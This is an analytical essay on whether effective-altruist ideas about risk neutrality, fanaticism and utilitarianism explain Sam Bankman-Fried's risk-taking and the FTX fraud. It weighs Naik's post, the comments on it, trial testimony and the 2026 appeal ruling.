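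This argument strongly supports risk neutrality but only weakly supports going all in. A commenter calculated that a donor who bets one coin at a time has about a 4% chance of reaching 1,024 coins. That gives each resident a 1 in 25 chance of being saved, compared with 1 in 840 if the donor goes all in. Going all in is the best strategy if the pharmacist will play only ten rounds. But with unlimited rounds and a fixed number of people to save, even a risk-neutral donor should make small bets.

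The essay applies risk neutrality most confidently to ordinary donors. It endorses betting everything they plan to give away, double or nothing, with a 51% chance of winning, as long as losing wouldn't seriously harm others. For the annual budget of GiveWell, which recommends charities, it would accept the same bet with a 60% chance of winning but not 51%, and it notes that applying Kelly's rule to all the money promised to EA gives the same answers. It rejects risk neutrality for the very largest donors, and says that the second $100 million spent on AI safety research achieves much less than the first.

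*On Kelly and altruism* comes to a similar view, more tentatively. Small donors who share a goal can often bet above Kelly, but they should bet more cautiously as they become a large part of the donor pool. Bankman-Fried had defended his large stakes partly by saying that everyone giving to a cause should count as "one portfolio". That is a good reason for a student with $1,000 to take risks, but by 2022 Bankman-Fried made up so much of the portfolio that it was a reason for him to take fewer.

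### Evolved caution and long tails

The longest argument under Naik's post was about whether people are right to dislike risk. One commenter, who had taken a class with the psychologist Amos Tversky in the 1980s, blamed Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on cognitive biases for the belief among clever people that risk aversion is a flaw to train away. He said animals evolve to avoid catastrophes, such as starving on a cold night, and don't simply maximise the calories they gather. In a postscript, he worried that people use the same expected-value reasoning to weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of extinction, which he considered far more dangerous than anything Bankman-Fried did.

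Someone replied that economists don't call risk aversion a bias, since it follows from the diminishing value of income, and the commenter agreed about income. His animal example works much the same way. A bird that needs 10 calories to survive the night should take a sure 10 over an even chance of 30 or nothing, because the extra calories are worth little and getting none would kill it. Caution therefore makes sense for the bird, but the example doesn't show that a donor should be cautious when each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

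Another participant thought the problem was limited to finance and quoted a comment by Joseph Richardson. Richardson argued that results in most fields have a long right tail, with many modest outcomes and a few enormous successes. Financial exchanges have a long left tail, because they usually do well but occasionally collapse. People judge their chances mainly from recent experience, so they take too little risk when the long tail is on the right and too much when it is on the left. A business that makes $1 million in 99 months out of 100 and loses $200 million in the other loses about $1 million a month on average, but its owner may go years without a bad month.

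This helps explain why advice that suits a student with a startup idea could be so bad for the owner of an exchange. Founding FTX offered a small chance of a huge gain, but holding billions of dollars of deposits added a small chance of a huge loss. Richardson suspected that such cases were very rare and had few lessons for other effective altruists. He gave no evidence for that, and some work outside finance, such as research on dangerous pathogens, also nearly always goes well but could occasionally end in disaster.

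## Whether the ideas changed what Bankman-Fried did

Although 80,000 Hours praised Bankman-Fried too late to have started him on his career, MacAskill influenced him early enough to have done so. The two men met in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to a *New Yorker* article that Naik quotes, Bankman-Fried had recently become vegan and was looking for "a righteous path", and MacAskill pitched him on earning to give. Naik says Bankman-Fried confirmed MacAskill's influence in both the Stanford talk and the 80,000 Hours interview. Bankman-Fried went on to work at Jane Street, a trading firm, and founded Alameda in 2017.

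So EA helped to choose his career. Whether it also made him take bigger risks, or break the law, is a separate matter.

### Naik's causal case

Naik asks why FTX didn't become more careful as it grew. He thinks four pressures usually make a company more cautious once people depend on it.

| Pressure towards caution | What Naik thinks happened at FTX | Does he blame EA? |
|---|---|---|
| The owners have more of their own money to lose | Because Bankman-Fried valued money linearly, a good bet felt much the same at $5 billion as at $5 million | Yes |
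| The founders care about the work and dread failing in public | He saw the business mainly as a gamble to make money | Yes |
| Investors, staff and customers could lose out | The companies grew large with few outside stakeholders and kept a lot secret | Not directly |
| Regulators, hackers and the press apply pressure | Few outsiders understood the new industry, so pressure came only at the end | Mostly no, though he thinks admiration for Bankman-Fried stopped people in EA from noticing |

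Naik's point about the owners' money is good because it follows directly from a belief in linear returns. He says his point about attachment is a guess, yet he then traces it "very directly" to EA. Plenty of founders care more about the money than the product without needing a philosophy to do so.

The trial evidence doesn't fit Naik's account of the stakeholders. According to Parker, Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he often complained to Bankman-Fried about large spending on real estate and on deals with celebrities and stadiums. Can Sun, the general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money, and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts didn't support any. Ellison testified that he told her to send a lender a false balance sheet. So some people were in a position to restrain Bankman-Fried, but he ignored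 some of them and deceived others. Naik blames EA for encouraging risk but not for encouraging dishonesty. If deception kept people from restraining Bankman-Fried, a theory about risk explains only part of what went wrong.

Naik then imagines three ways history might have gone differently. He thinks that without the push for earning to give, there is a good chance Bankman-Fried would have worked directly on a cause, perhaps animal welfare, which had been his original plan. This is plausible given what MacAskill told Bankman-Fried, but it shows only that EA was one of many things, including his friendship with Gary Wang, that led him to FTX.

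Naik thinks that without the push to be ambitious, Bankman-Fried might have stayed happily at Jane Street and given away part of his salary. He points to Bankman-Fried's old blog, which reads like the work of an ordinary donor. The dates are a problem here too, since Bankman-Fried had left Jane Street by 2017 and Naik doesn't identify a push for ambition that early.

The third scenario matters most. Naik thinks that if Bankman-Fried hadn't believed in linear returns, he would probably have left after Alameda's first trading successes and donated the money. That may be so, but many founders who don't plan to give anything away also keep going after making their first fortune, because they enjoy winning or want to be important. Bankman-Fried could have had the same reasons.

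Alameda's history also counts against a simple link between EA and recklessness. Tara Mac Aulay, who helped to found the firm and had previously run the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote after the collapse that she and a group of colleagues had quit in April 2018, partly over risk management and business ethics. Since people who shared Bankman-Fried's ideas objected to how he ran the firm, the ideas weren't sufficient to explain what he did, though they may still have been necessary.

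### Two comments on the post

Replying to the scenario about ambition, a commenter who had worked with Bankman-Fried said he had seemed "extremely ambitious and hard to influence" and doubted that EA's culture of ambition had much effect on him. Naik had no such first-hand evidence about his character. But the commenter called the impression limited and asked to hear from people who knew him better. The comment also describes Bankman-Fried as an adult running a business. He may have been more open to advice at 20 than at 28, and by his own account he did listen to MacAskill.

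An anonymous commenter took the opposite view and called the link between Bankman-Fried's risk-taking and philosophy "plainly obvious". The commenter blamed *fanaticism*, the view in decision theory that a tiny chance of a vast enough good is better than a certain moderate good. On this view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion lives is better than saving one life for sure. The commenter cited *In Defense of Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and suggested that its mathematical rigour would have appealed to someone like Bankman-Fried.

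In rough outline, one argument in that work starts with one life saved for certain. Cutting the chance of success by 1% and multiplying the number of lives by ten looks like an improvement, and so does each further step of the same kind. But after a thousand steps, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 in 20,000. Anyone who prefers the original certainty must either reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step.

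The argument is serious, but it isn't needed to explain Bankman-Fried. The gambles he discussed in public had odds of 10%, 20% or 51%, and ordinary risk neutrality is enough to justify taking them. Fanaticism could still have mattered by making the far future seem so valuable that customers' losses hardly counted. The commenter's only evidence that he knew the idea is a passage from his blog about 10^58 future humans. It opens with "The argument, roughly goes", so he was summarising the reasoning and may not have accepted it.

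The commenter then challenges anyone who disagrees to show by calculation that Bankman-Fried's decisions had negative expected value, and says that until someone does, people should admit that his behaviour came from his philosophy. But the expected value of a bet doesn't show why someone made it, since people can make a bad bet because they miscalculated or a good one because they like gambling. Finding out why he acted would require his own estimates, such as how likely he thought he was to be caught. The comment is better evidence that the link seemed obvious to some people that week than that the link existed.

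### Dishonesty as a rival explanation

Oliver Habryka's comments, which Naik quotes, suggest a simpler explanation. Habryka said that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty and vindictiveness, and that almost everyone he talked to had told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied substantially more than most people. Those who passed on their concerns seemed afraid of retribution and asked for confidentiality. None of them expected large-scale fraud. Habryka had also complained about press coverage of Bankman-Fried's beanbag and Toyota Corolla, because he was confident that the people promoting it knew about the lavish property in the Bahamas.

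If this is right, Bankman-Fried was already willing to deceive people before Alameda got into trouble, and his views on risk matter less. But Habryka was mostly relaying what others had told him in confidence, and he wrote in the week of the collapse, when people could easily remember their old suspicions as stronger than they had been.

Naik doesn't think Bankman-Fried's lavish living undermines the case that his motive was altruistic. He argues that a man who only wanted luxury could have cashed out after making a few hundred million dollars. But this argument doesn't count against a desire for power or fame, which has no natural stopping point.

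Naik's suggestion that altruism made the lying easier rests on a documentary about Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. In it, Ariely also said that lie detectors have more trouble catching lies told for charity. The fake-data allegations Naik had heard about concern different research. In 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in a paper Ariely co-wrote on whether signing an honesty pledge at the top of a form makes people more truthful. The journal retracted the paper, and Ariely denied fabricating anything.

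The retraction doesn't cover the charity experiments, and other researchers have found some support for the general idea. Scott Wiltermuth, for example, found in 2011 that people cheat more when someone else shares the proceeds. But these are laboratory games played for small sums, and we can learn very little from them about why someone would deceive customers about billions of dollars.

### Ellison's testimony

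The best evidence of how Bankman-Fried thought comes from Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend and the former head of Alameda. She testified in October 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian and thought attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work. She said he believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most utility. She also said he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good.

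She described one business decision that fits this attitude closely. In 2021 he was considering another $3 billion of venture investments, and he had her work out what would happen if markets fell. She warned him that Alameda might then be unable to repay its lenders without using FTX customers' money, but he went ahead with the investments.

Ellison had reasons to shift responsibility onto Bankman-Fried, since she was testifying under a cooperation agreement and hoping for a lighter sentence. According to Parker, she said his management had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". On risk, though, her account closely matches what he had told Tyler Cowen in public the year before.

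Her claim about rules has some support too. Three days after Naik's post, the journalist Kelsey Piper published in Vox messages she had exchanged with Bankman-Fried. She reminded him that he had told her he opposed doing unethical things for a greater good, and he replied that this was "not true, not really". When she asked whether the ethics talk was mostly a front, he agreed, but added that there was more to it. He later said he had been talking about the gestures companies make for good publicity. In the messages he disowned the promise to respect ordinary moral rules, and a committed utilitarian of the kind Ellison described might do the same. He could therefore still have believed in EA, though many readers took the messages as a confession that he never had.

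If Ellison is right, Bankman-Fried's philosophy may have done more damage by weakening his respect for rules than by encouraging him to gamble. A risk-neutral person who refuses to steal would have let Alameda default in June 2022. Naik is right about what the EA movement said publicly about honesty, and utilitarianism isn't the same as EA. But the two are close enough that Naik should perhaps have looked harder at whether utilitarianism weakened Bankman-Fried's respect for rules.

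### The sentence and the appeal

Judge Kaplan discussed the coin story when he sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024. He thought a willingness to make such bets was evident throughout the case. In his view, Bankman-Fried had weighed what he could gain against the chance of being caught, and had been doing so since Jane Street because it was in his nature. Kaplan also thought Bankman-Fried had wanted great political influence. Neumeister reports that the judge found Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at the trial.

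Kaplan heard the witnesses himself, so his view deserves some weight. But he inferred it from the same testimony, mainly Ellison's, and he was deciding on a sentence rather than investigating where Bankman-Fried's ideas came from. His reference to Jane Street doesn't show whether Bankman-Fried's risk-taking came from his nature or from ideas, because Bankman-Fried met MacAskill before he worked there. Traders at firms like Jane Street routinely think in terms of expected value, so he could also have picked up the habit from them rather than from EA.

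Parker writes in the appeal ruling of 12 June 2026 that customers' money paid for a lavish lifestyle as well as investments, political donations and real estate. This spending doesn't settle Bankman-Fried's motives, because a ruthless altruist would put money into investments and political donations, but so would someone who wanted power. The real estate is harder to defend as philanthropy.

He has kept fighting the case. Kaplan had already rejected his request for a new trial in April, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026), and he applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) is dated 4 August but covers the June ruling, not a further defeat. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His petition raises two questions, neither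 of them about why he did it. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, they are whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this kind of fraud trial and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is constitutional. EconoTimes reported in late October that the government's response was due on 16 November and that the court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

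### Why the repayments don't vindicate the bet

Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction To the US Supreme Court* (2026) quotes his lawyer Jeffrey Fisher telling CNN that "the victims did not lose money". On appeal, Bankman-Fried also pointed to his $500 million investment in Anthropic, which would later be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. The court held that later gains were irrelevant. Parker explains that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it.

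Another reason, apart from the law, is that repaying customers doesn't make a secret bet with their deposits a good one for them. Suppose an exchange stakes $1 billion of deposits on an even chance of tripling the money or losing it all. If the bet wins, the owner returns $1 billion to the customers and keeps $2 billion. If it loses, the customers lose everything. On average, the bet gains $500 million, but the owner gains $1 billion and the customers lose $500 million. At best, the customers get back what was already theirs, and they never agreed to the bet.

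Even if he honestly thought he could cover everyone's deposits, another defence the repayments might seem to support, he was relying on assets that were likely to lose value just when he needed them. He told the jury that Alameda had about $10 billion more in assets than debts, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX, but that within days this margin had shrunk to barely above zero. Much of Alameda's wealth was in cryptocurrencies tied to FTX, which lost value when FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. A risk-neutral investor who was thinking clearly would have counted that risk too.

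### Later accounts of his motives

Bankman-Fried denies gambling with stolen money. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (McKay, 2026), he told The Economist in October 2026 that FTX had been "a legitimate and successful business" that suffered a run. At his trial he blamed the lack of a risk management team and a chief risk officer. That is partly believable, since FTX was badly run. But bad bookkeeping doesn't explain the special withdrawal privileges in the code, and Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had him falsify and backdate revenue figures. Bankman-Fried's philosophy could also explain the missing risk officer, because someone who thinks most people are far too cautious has little reason to hire one.

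Michael Lewis, who spent months with Bankman-Fried for his book *Going Infinite* (2023), portrayed him sympathetically as an odd young man who put probabilities on everything. In 2024 he argued that Bankman-Fried didn't have the "character of a thief", according to Slashdot. Many reviewers thought Lewis had grown too fond of his subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the book's anecdotes as strong evidence of guilt. Lewis's unusual access makes him a valuable source on Bankman-Fried's personality but a less reliable judge of his honesty.

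Wise (2026), in *The Altruists on Netflix is unbelievable*, complains that a Netflix drama portrays a lucid, premeditated fraudster as one of two tragic soulmates.

In 2024, MacAskill doubted that the fraud had come from a careful calculation. He drew on the work of Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that they seldom weighed costs and benefits before breaking the law. Most acted on intuition and gave little thought to the victims. MacAskill had recruited Bankman-Fried and advised his foundation, so this conclusion is convenient for him, but it could still be right. It fits the panicked use of customers' money in June 2022 better than it fits the investments of 2021, when Bankman-Fried had a forecast of the danger.

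### What would tell the explanations apart

I think sincere belief best explains his general appetite for risk. He described the same view to students, to journalists over dinner and to his own staff, and it often made him look strange. It is much less clear that the belief caused the fraud.

Records from the time would be the most useful evidence. If he was acting on the doctrine, notes or messages from before the big decisions should show him estimating the odds, counting the harm to customers and sometimes turning down an exciting bet because the numbers were bad. If he was rationalising, the estimates would tend to appear after he had made up his mind, or shift until they gave the answer he wanted. Ellison's 2021 forecast hints at something worse than either, because he asked for the calculation, got a frightening answer and carried on. Her testimony alone can't show whether he thought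 the gamble was worth it or just didn't want to stop.

People who knew Bankman-Fried before 2012 would be the most useful witnesses for separating the influence of EA from that of his personality. If he was already staking everything on long shots as a teenager, then his taste for gambling predated MacAskill, who only gave him a cause to gamble for. His colleagues at Jane Street could also help, since they saw him after he had joined the movement but while he was trading under someone else's limits. If poor controls were the main problem, FTX's errors should have gone in both directions, sometimes leaving customers with too much money and Alameda with too little, but the arrangements described at the trial favoured Alameda.
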